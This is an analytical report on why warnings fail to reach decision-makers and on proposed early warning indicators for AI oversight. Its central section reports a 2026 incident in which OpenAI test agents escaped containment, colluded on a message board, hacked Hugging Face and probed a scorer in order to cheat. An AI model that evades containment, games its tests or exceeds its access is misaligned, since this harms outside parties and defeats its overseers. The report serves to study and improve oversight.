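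Using models from different companies may not solve this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation may come from the questions rather than from how the companies built the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts because some questions are easy and others are hard. For example, most human forecasters would also get an unexpected election result wrong.

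The size of the overlap matters more than its cause when choosing a second reviewer, because a reviewer who misses the same faults as the first adds little protection. But the cause affects the remedy. If the overlap comes from similar training, a person or a conventional testing program may catch what the models miss. If some faults are just very hard to find, a different kind of reviewer may not help much.

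### Warnings that do not reach the people who can act

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official reports on British accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and found that a disaster usually follows an "incubation period", in which events that conflict with people's beliefs about a hazard build up unnoticed or misunderstood. Barkett and colleagues summarise his explanation as "failures of foresight", in which people overlooked the early signs because of what their culture had taught them about hazards and how to avoid them. The incubation period ends when something happens that people can't explain away.

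The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, had been developing for at least 18 months. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure in the cooling system fell as water escaped, but the gauge the operators relied on showed the water level rising. They apparently concluded there was plenty of water, and interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so the event was a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not.

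At least three people in different organisations recognised the danger. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, the core might well have lost its covering of water. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that his warning led to no new instructions. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear plants, pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, also analysed the problem, and both Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator received his analysis.

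At Three Mile Island, the same type of valve stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They reduced the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and water kept escaping for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the casing failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. Very little radiation reached the public, but the commission expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion.

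The commission called the underlying problem a lack of "closure". People raised important safety issues and sometimes studied them, but did not reach a decision or tell the operators who most needed to know. The warning after Davis-Besse could work only if Babcock & Wilcox wrote new instructions and its customers taught them to their staff, and nobody made sure this happened. Companies that build products on another firm's AI model are in a similar position to those customers, because they may never hear about a fault that someone else has already found.

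The industry's safety record also made the warnings easier to set aside. After years without evidence that a plant had hurt any member of the public, the commission wrote, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". But American plants had completed only a little over 400 reactor-years of operation. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a harmful accident rate of up to 0.75 per cent per reactor-year. At that upper limit, the 72 reactors in operation would have a harmful accident about every two years.

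Better evidence was available in a 1974 federal study, which included estimates of the probability of small leaks as well as large ones. The commission concluded from the study's figures that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within its first 400 reactor-years. The regulator had not used the study systematically when it reviewed plant designs, and had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

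### Harm to people with little voice

The engineers who warned about the relief valve were in a good position to understand the fault, but when a system harms thousands of separate people, each may see only their own case. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example, although it was simple automation, not modern AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described "a system of business rules" that could only follow fixed instructions.

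The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. By law, a person's benefits depended on their actual income in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Unless that person could supply better evidence, sometimes from five years earlier, the system would classify some of the benefits as overpaid and the government would demand the money back.

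Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's findings, which shows how quickly the scheme grew. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, checking each one and contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent out 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those whose cases had gone through the online system.

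Recipients could not easily tell that the averaging method was at fault. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and officials had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the first letters. The eventual refunds averaged about A$1,960 per person, a lot for someone on benefits but far less than a court case might cost. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department corrected the winners' debts while continuing to use averaging on everyone else.

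Institutions that could have looked at the whole scheme did little to stop it. In 2014, government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Department employees had contributed substantially to that report, and ministers cited it against their critics. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion of debts.

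Newspapers and welfare organisations were describing wrong debts within months of Robodebt's full launch, and the commission found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. It also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of a gap that grows without anyone deciding that it should, but much better evidence that people can complain in large numbers and win individual cases without stopping the system that harms them.

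The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, so that one person's success could help others. This remedy depends on people knowing they have something to challenge. People targeted by Robodebt at least received a demand for money, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system may not know that a computer was involved.

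### How many weaknesses come to light quietly?

Most of what people know about latent weaknesses comes from inquiries into disasters, so people may overestimate how often weaknesses stay hidden until an incident. Suppose audits and tests reveal 90 weaknesses and incidents reveal another 10. The public hears about all 10 revealed by incidents but only 9 of the other 90. An outsider who counted the 19 known cases would conclude that incidents reveal more than half of all weaknesses, when they actually reveal 10 per cent.

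Engineers have sometimes found serious faults without the public hearing about them. In 1978, William LeMessurier concluded that a strong storm could topple Citicorp Center, a 59-storey Manhattan tower that he had helped design and that had opened the year before. Welders strengthened its joints at night, and most New Yorkers learned of the danger only when a magazine described it in 1995. If the tower had fallen, it would probably have become a standard case in the study of disasters.

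Hospitals also look for latent faults in advance. *Systematic risk management for a planned gas shutdown* describes how a university hospital searched for them before it shut off the gas supply to its high-care unit, though it notes that people usually recognise such faults only after something has gone wrong. The hospital could prepare because it knew when the stress was coming. An AI company could do the same before giving a model access to a new tool.

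In AI, METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report and Manji's discovery about approvals at Bashi AI both came without an accident. Kaur found a weakness in public safety tests mainly by calculation. If an old model failed 1 per cent of the time, none of eight well-known test suites had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model failed half as often. The largest, with 2,100 questions, had a 59 per cent chance. A reliable comparison would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

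People sometimes find a weakness before it causes an accident, but later than they should have. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Less than about a centimetre of lining was holding back the pressure. They were inspecting for cracks at the regulator's request, after other plants had found some. The discovery prevented an accident, but the corrosion had been going on for years, and the regulator had let the plant postpone the inspection by several weeks.

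People often notice a problem before an incident, but organisations act only afterwards. At Three Mile Island and in Robodebt, experts had identified the central fault before the worst harm occurred. The accident and the court case mainly forced others to accept what those experts already knew.

Auditors can sometimes estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found. Suppose two auditors examine the same system separately and each finds 20 weaknesses, ten of which are the same. The second auditor found half of the weaknesses on the first one's list, so each auditor probably finds about half of all the weaknesses. That implies a total of about 40, of which the two have found 30, leaving about ten undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the auditors work independently and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. Two copies of the same AI model would probably produce nearly identical lists,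 so the estimate would suggest that almost nothing was left to find even if many weaknesses remained.

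## What did the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this and took nine days to discover that its own models were responsible. As at Three Mile Island, people inside the organisation had seen signs of the problem well before the harm.

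The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They ran as separate agents that should have worked alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited, but points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

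### Who knew, and what they decided

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | Who knew | What they decided | What did not reach others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not published the team's decision | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board |
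| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board | They advised that the run could continue | The same leaders still did not know about the board |
| 4–5 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They shut the service down, repaired it and rebuilt it | The responders' leaders did not see the significance of agents communicating |
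| 7 July | OpenAI staff knew of the repairs | They resumed the tests | The earlier observations had not changed how OpenAI ran the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer | Neither company knew whose model it was |
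| 19 July | An alert told OpenAI's security staff about unusual activity in its own systems | They began stopping the tests | They did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July |

The late-May observation came about six and a half weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI was training the research model during this period and later found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often over one of the training runs. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The agents that set up a new message board in July came from a model that had trained while an earlier board and unauthorised internet access were available. A quicker response in May might therefore have prevented some of the behaviour from becoming established, as well as closing the route the agents were using.

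On 27 June, the on-call staff knew many of the relevant facts, including that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and move through OpenAI's network. OpenAI has not explained why the staff thought the run could continue. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have let the run continue because hacking looked normal during a hacking test, which made it hard to recognise when the agents had gone beyond the test.

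OpenAI treated the problem more seriously after the July outage. Responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. But the models could still look for other flaws, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

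The people who restarted the tests could have decided differently if they had put all three observations together. The outage on its own looked like the result of a software flaw that a repair could fix, but alongside the May and June observations it looked like the latest sign that these models kept trying to get around their restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident.

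OpenAI's discovery of its role in the attack also depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not their attack on Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed that lead.

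### Safeguards and monitoring that did not cover the tests

OpenAI's released products have safeguards that were absent from these tests. Filters block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. These monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests involved in the incident. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

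OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a model that refused to hack would have scored badly. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a monitor could have read the agents' reasoning and alerted staff without changing what the test measured.

As a result, a highly capable model with its hacking safeguards turned off received less scrutiny than many ordinary coding assistants. An overall coverage figure could easily hide this, because a company that monitors 90 per cent of its agents' activity may still leave every hacking test unmonitored. *Coverage* is more useful when a company reports it separately for its most dangerous activities.

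Companies run capability tests partly to find out which safeguards a model needs, and the risks of the tests themselves are easy to overlook. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) argues that companies should include internal tests in their continuous risk management because the tests can expose outsiders to harm. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run this test and no chance to prepare for it.

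OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its existing safeguards would have helped. Adding the instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and do not show that the safeguards would have stopped all the agents. Hundreds of agents were sharing what they found, so one agent's success could have helped the others.

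OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is limited evidence that the monitors would catch a new incident, because the company had used its investigation of this one to make them better at finding this type of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the developers had not seen when they adjusted the monitors.

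An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. But monitors that read the agents' reasoning might have given staff clearer evidence. One agent described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", which is harder to dismiss than unusual network traffic. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

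### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the models' behaviour. The three organisations agreed on seven questions about matters such as which models took part, how they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

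The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The late-May observation fell outside the dates covered, and the seven questions did not include the staff's decisions in June and July. Almost everything the public knows about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI.

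Three researchers did the work over six days on site. OpenAI first planned for two days but invited them back twice to look at more data. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Even if all three had worked full-time for all six days, each would have had to read about 72 records a day to get through them all.

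The researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR warns that these agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records they were reading, and may have deceived the researchers without their noticing. In one case, an agent's summary did not make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but they had to rely substantially on the AI agents to examine so much material in the time available.

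The researchers did not have access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The researchers also disclose that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

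A two-day investigation could have given the public a misleading account. During the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, they received nearly 1,200 records, including some they already had, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of what happened "shifted greatly" after it received the fuller data.

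The explanation of why the models attacked Hugging Face changed over time. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the main message board. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares the published accounts and notes that they still differ on the models' motives but agree on whose models they were.

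The test also encouraged cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some were probably impossible to solve in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators had not meant to include impossible tasks, but OpenAI knew which tasks its models had never solved and could have given them a safe way to stop.

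The public learned about the earlier warnings gradually. OpenAI's first statement called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention them. In early August, the company described the message board and the July outage in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) noted that companies usually give such details in a blog post or written report. OpenAI's technical report later that month added the late-May observation and the 27 June decision. But the report left out the exact instructions staff had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

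OpenAI could have disclosed less. According to Booth, the new frontier AI laws in California and New York require companies to report such incidents only if they could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that an earlier version would have covered this incident, but that lobbying weakened it. It is uncertain whether the EU's duty to report serious incidents covered the unreleased model.

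### A security lapse or a sign that oversight is lagging?

Much of the evidence fits a security lapse at one company. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineering contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that the test environment was not fully sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their high-risk systems from the internet. OpenAI also had monitors that it did not use in these tests, and its staff had the authority to stop the run. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts blame a badly built test environment, but argues that they miss the point by playing down the fact that a misaligned AI went rogue.

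A better environment might well have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the models were trying to do. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning methods that conflicted with what their developers wanted, to solve hard tasks.

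Incidents at other companies suggest that the problem goes beyond OpenAI. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) cites a September Reuters report of a fourth cybersecurity incident at Anthropic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

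These reports do not show how fast the problem is growing, because companies may have searched their records more carefully after July and the cases METR counted vary in severity. Several companies could have made the same basic security mistakes, but a fault in OpenAI's test environment cannot explain what happened elsewhere.

The speed of events on 19 July is better evidence that oversight lagged behind capability. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Investigating an unexplained alert and starting to shut down its cause the same afternoon would normally seem quick, but here it was too slow to prevent a serious breach.

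The two explanations are compatible, and lagging oversight probably contributed to the security lapse. OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. It had also tested the environment before relying on it. Those precautions might have been adequate for less capable models, but they failed against agents that could find unknown flaws and share them. An employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that escapes had become familiar inside the company. This would fit Vaughan's idea of normalised deviance, although one anonymous comment is not enough to establish it.

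OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the breach and could have stopped the tests each time, so the evidence does not show that the models were beyond human control. But the staff did not recognise how serious the signs were or combine what different teams knew. Better containment would have helped, and so would a rule requiring staff to stop a test after any unexplained escape attempt until somebody understood it.

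One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Jackson and Ford conclude that everyone responsible for frontier AI is completely unprepared, but one incident, known mainly through OpenAI's own account, is too little evidence for that. Their complaint about the investigation is much better supported, since OpenAI chose the investigators and its agreement with them left out the staff decisions that let the tests continue. Alabama's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, may be better placed to find out how staff made those decisions.

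## Which early warning indicators have been proposed?

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator counts harm already done. In the Hugging Face incident, the number of servers on which OpenAI's agents ran code is a lagging indicator. The share of OpenAI's hacking tests that ran without AI monitors would have been a leading indicator, because the tests already lacked these monitors before the agents reached Hugging Face.

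Most of the indicators proposed for AI date from 2026. Some measure how quickly institutions respond, while others compare a model's risk with its safeguards, track how much AI research is done by AI, or rate how well governments have prepared. AI companies hold much of the data needed for these indicators.

### Delay and coverage

Liu proposes a way to time each of the three governance lags in embodied AI, and adds coverage as a check on the results.

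| Indicator | Definition | Who holds the data | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting latency | Time until a deployment and its effects become reliably visible | Companies that supply, install or use the system | Reports describe a situation that has already changed |
| Institutional response time | Time from a verified signal to a substantive response | The responsible authority | Signals stay open for months |
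| Distributional adjustment time | Time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or local jobs to the delivery of support | Statistical and welfare agencies | Help arrives long after people lose income |
| Coverage | Share of deployments that standard reports include | Nobody, unless someone counts all deployments | A low or falling share |

Liu proposes that large companies file regular reports on each system, listing the model version, supplier, site, tasks affected, hours the system ran and any changes in the workforce. Until such reports exist, governments could use cruder indicators, such as spending on automation and notices of job cuts.

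For a warehouse, Liu suggests that a review might start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. It might also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them.

Response time can be misleading without coverage, the share of AI systems in use that the regulator knows about. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI system to screen job applicants, but only 100 report their systems to the regulator. Five per cent of the systems have a serious fault from the start of the year. Reports take 30 days to arrive and the regulator needs another 20 to have a fault repaired, so it deals with every fault it knows about within 50 days. But it knows about only five faults, and the other 45 last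 all year because they are in unreported systems.

| Regulator | Coverage | Time to repair | Faults repaired | Days of faulty use in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10% | 50 days | 5 of 50 | 16,675 |
| Twice as fast | 10% | 25 days | 5 of 50 | 16,550 |
| Half as fast, with twice the coverage | 20% | 100 days | 10 of 50 | 15,600 |

Doubling the regulator's speed reduces faulty use by less than 1 per cent, while doubling its coverage reduces faulty use by about 6 per cent, even if each repair then takes twice as long. A government that judged the regulator only on response time would prefer the wrong option. The example also assumes that the companies that report are typical. If careful companies are more likely to report, the regulator will find fewer than five faults and may conclude that faults are rare.

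This regulator would not know that its coverage was 10 per cent, because it has no list of the other 900 companies. It could estimate the figure from a separate source, such as a supplier's sales records. If the records name 50 customers and five of them have filed reports, coverage is probably around 10 per cent. But sales records would miss any system that a company had built for itself.

### A scheme modelled on bank regulation

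Coverage counts a simple chatbot and a powerful research agent as one deployment each. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes indicators that give more weight to riskier models. These indicators follow Basel III, the international banking standards that regulators agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks with riskier loans to hold more capital to absorb losses. Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards for AI models that could do more damage, starting with those that developers use internally.

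Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, measured in FLOP, as the AI Act's threshold is. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

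Because the three factors multiply, a very capable model in a sealed environment would score almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum R for highly capable models and would recalculate ECAR whenever a model's reach changed. The July 2026 incident shows why the minimum matters, because OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated" and an assessor who accepted that description would have given the models a very low R.

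Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tested a model by attacking it:

CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each group of testers i, h is the number of hours they worked, ι (iota) is a weight between 0 and 1 for their independence from the developer, and α (alpha) is a weight for their access to the model. Mehta gives α as 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune it, 0.4 for heavy use through the developer's interface and 0.2 for ordinary use. Mehta also mentions the testers' capability in the accompanying text, but the formula has no term for it.

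The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Testers give the model hostile prompts and long tasks, then check whether it still refuses dangerous requests, follows its developer's policies and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta does not specify how to combine these results into one number. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could also score higher than its behaviour outside tests justifies.

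The Capability Surge Index (CSI) is an industry-wide measure of how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers' leading models has been rising over recent weeks or quarters. Two faster signals supplement it: whether a model has crossed a preset danger threshold, and how quickly scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Safeguards would tighten during a surge and relax in calmer periods. Bank regulators make similar use of the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares lending as a share of the economy with its long-run trend, though economists dispute how well it works.

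| Indicator | Data needed | Who holds the data | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | Training compute, the model's permissions and its connections to other systems | The developer | A high score, or wide uncertainty about it |
| CRTH | Testing hours, and each tester's employer and access | The developer and outside testers | Too few weighted hours for the model's ECAR |
| ARS | Results from a standard set of tests | Whoever runs the tests | A low score |
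| CSI | ECAR for every major developer, plus capability tests | A government coordinator | A rapid rise |

The coordinator could also watch for problems that appear at several companies at once. One warning sign would be a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that worked against two or more developers' systems within the same reporting period. A single company would usually see only its own case. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive the reports in the United States, but the bureau has no power to demand them.

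### Mehta's worked example

Model X is an imaginary frontier model that works as a research agent inside an AI company. It has 400 users and broad access to tools, and it can add code to a system that feeds the company's products. The company has only partly disclosed which tools Model X can use, so the estimates of its autonomy and reach are given with ranges.

| Factor | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
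| C (training compute) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None given |
| A (autonomy) | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| R (reach) | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

Multiplying the central estimates gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the scheme uses the upper end of each range, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because the estimates are uncertain. A company therefore has a reason to disclose more, at least if its model is safer than outsiders assume.

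| Testers | Hours | Independence (ι) | Access (α) | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing, and Model X's 1,680 hours fall short of that after weighting. Its ARS of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75, because it becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from adding code until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and arrange more independent testing.

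Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders and every threshold in the example as illustrative. The independence weights have no empirical basis either, and the result depends heavily on them. If the company's own team had a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and Model X would pass. Even at 0.3, the company could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff alone. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier tests, which would make this harder.

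A less obvious weakness of ECAR is that it defines autonomy and reach relative to the current leader. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, each model's A would stay the same. The CSI's main component would then not reflect the increase, although the CSI's tests of AI agents might detect it. Mehta considers the moving standard appropriate, and it does keep the scale from becoming outdated. Adding a fixed scale would allow comparisons between years.

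Companies would also have a reason to manipulate their scores. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models, and Basel's current rules stop a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. Mehta would have AI developers disclose both their own ECAR and one based on standard tables. The comparison with banking is limited because auditors have no equivalent of a balance sheet for checking what a model can do. Mehta accepts that the formulas might look more rigorous than they are and so create false assurance, and proposes trial exercises before anyone relies on them.

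### How much AI research AI carries out

AI may speed up the development of its own successors. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the extent of this speed-up the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They think AI developers are best placed to measure it, since outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. But a company may not want to publish its measurements if its competitors don't publish theirs.

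In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did this work, and a separate Claude grader rated each category from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone).

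Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it entirely alone. The company's own models produced these ratings, so they would be more convincing if outside evaluators repeated a sample of them.

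Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway there if "substantially automates" means leading the work, but it passed the threshold some time ago if collaborating on the work counts. If planners don't define a threshold like this before the figures come in, people can choose the definition they prefer.

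The share of code that AI writes is easier to count but becoming less informative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. At Anthropic the share has passed 90 per cent, so it cannot rise much further, but the amount of code that needs review can keep growing.

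Researchers disagree about whether indicators should trigger action automatically. Mehta wants some restrictions to tighten as soon as a model crosses a threshold set in advance. Sarma and colleagues favour agreed points for reassessment but warn against treating them as automatic triggers. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached the top of difficult benchmarks without dramatic changes in policy, partly because people disputed what each milestone meant. An automatic rule would avoid that dispute, but it would apply even if the threshold turned out to be badly chosen.

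### Signs that oversight inside a company is falling behind

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap in AI research as the oversight it needs minus the oversight it gets. Automation can increase the need for oversight by producing more work to check, but it can also free researchers to do the checking, and AI agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit. A rise in AI's share of research therefore does not necessarily mean that oversight is getting worse. The paper proposes 14 measures and recommends using them in combination. Six relate most directly to oversight, and the developer holds the data for all six.

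| Indicator | Data needed | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Trials in which an AI system has instructions to sabotage research | Monitors catch a low or falling share of attempts |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff surveys when the company approves a training run or a release | Staff adopt AI recommendations with little scrutiny |
| Researchers' time | Software that records how staff divide their working day | Time spent on review falls as AI output grows |
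| Defects in AI work | A sample of AI output, with a record of who reviewed it and when faults came to light | More defects, or a longer wait before anyone finds them |
| Subversion incidents | Reports of AI systems sabotaging real work or hiding misbehaviour | More frequent or more serious incidents |
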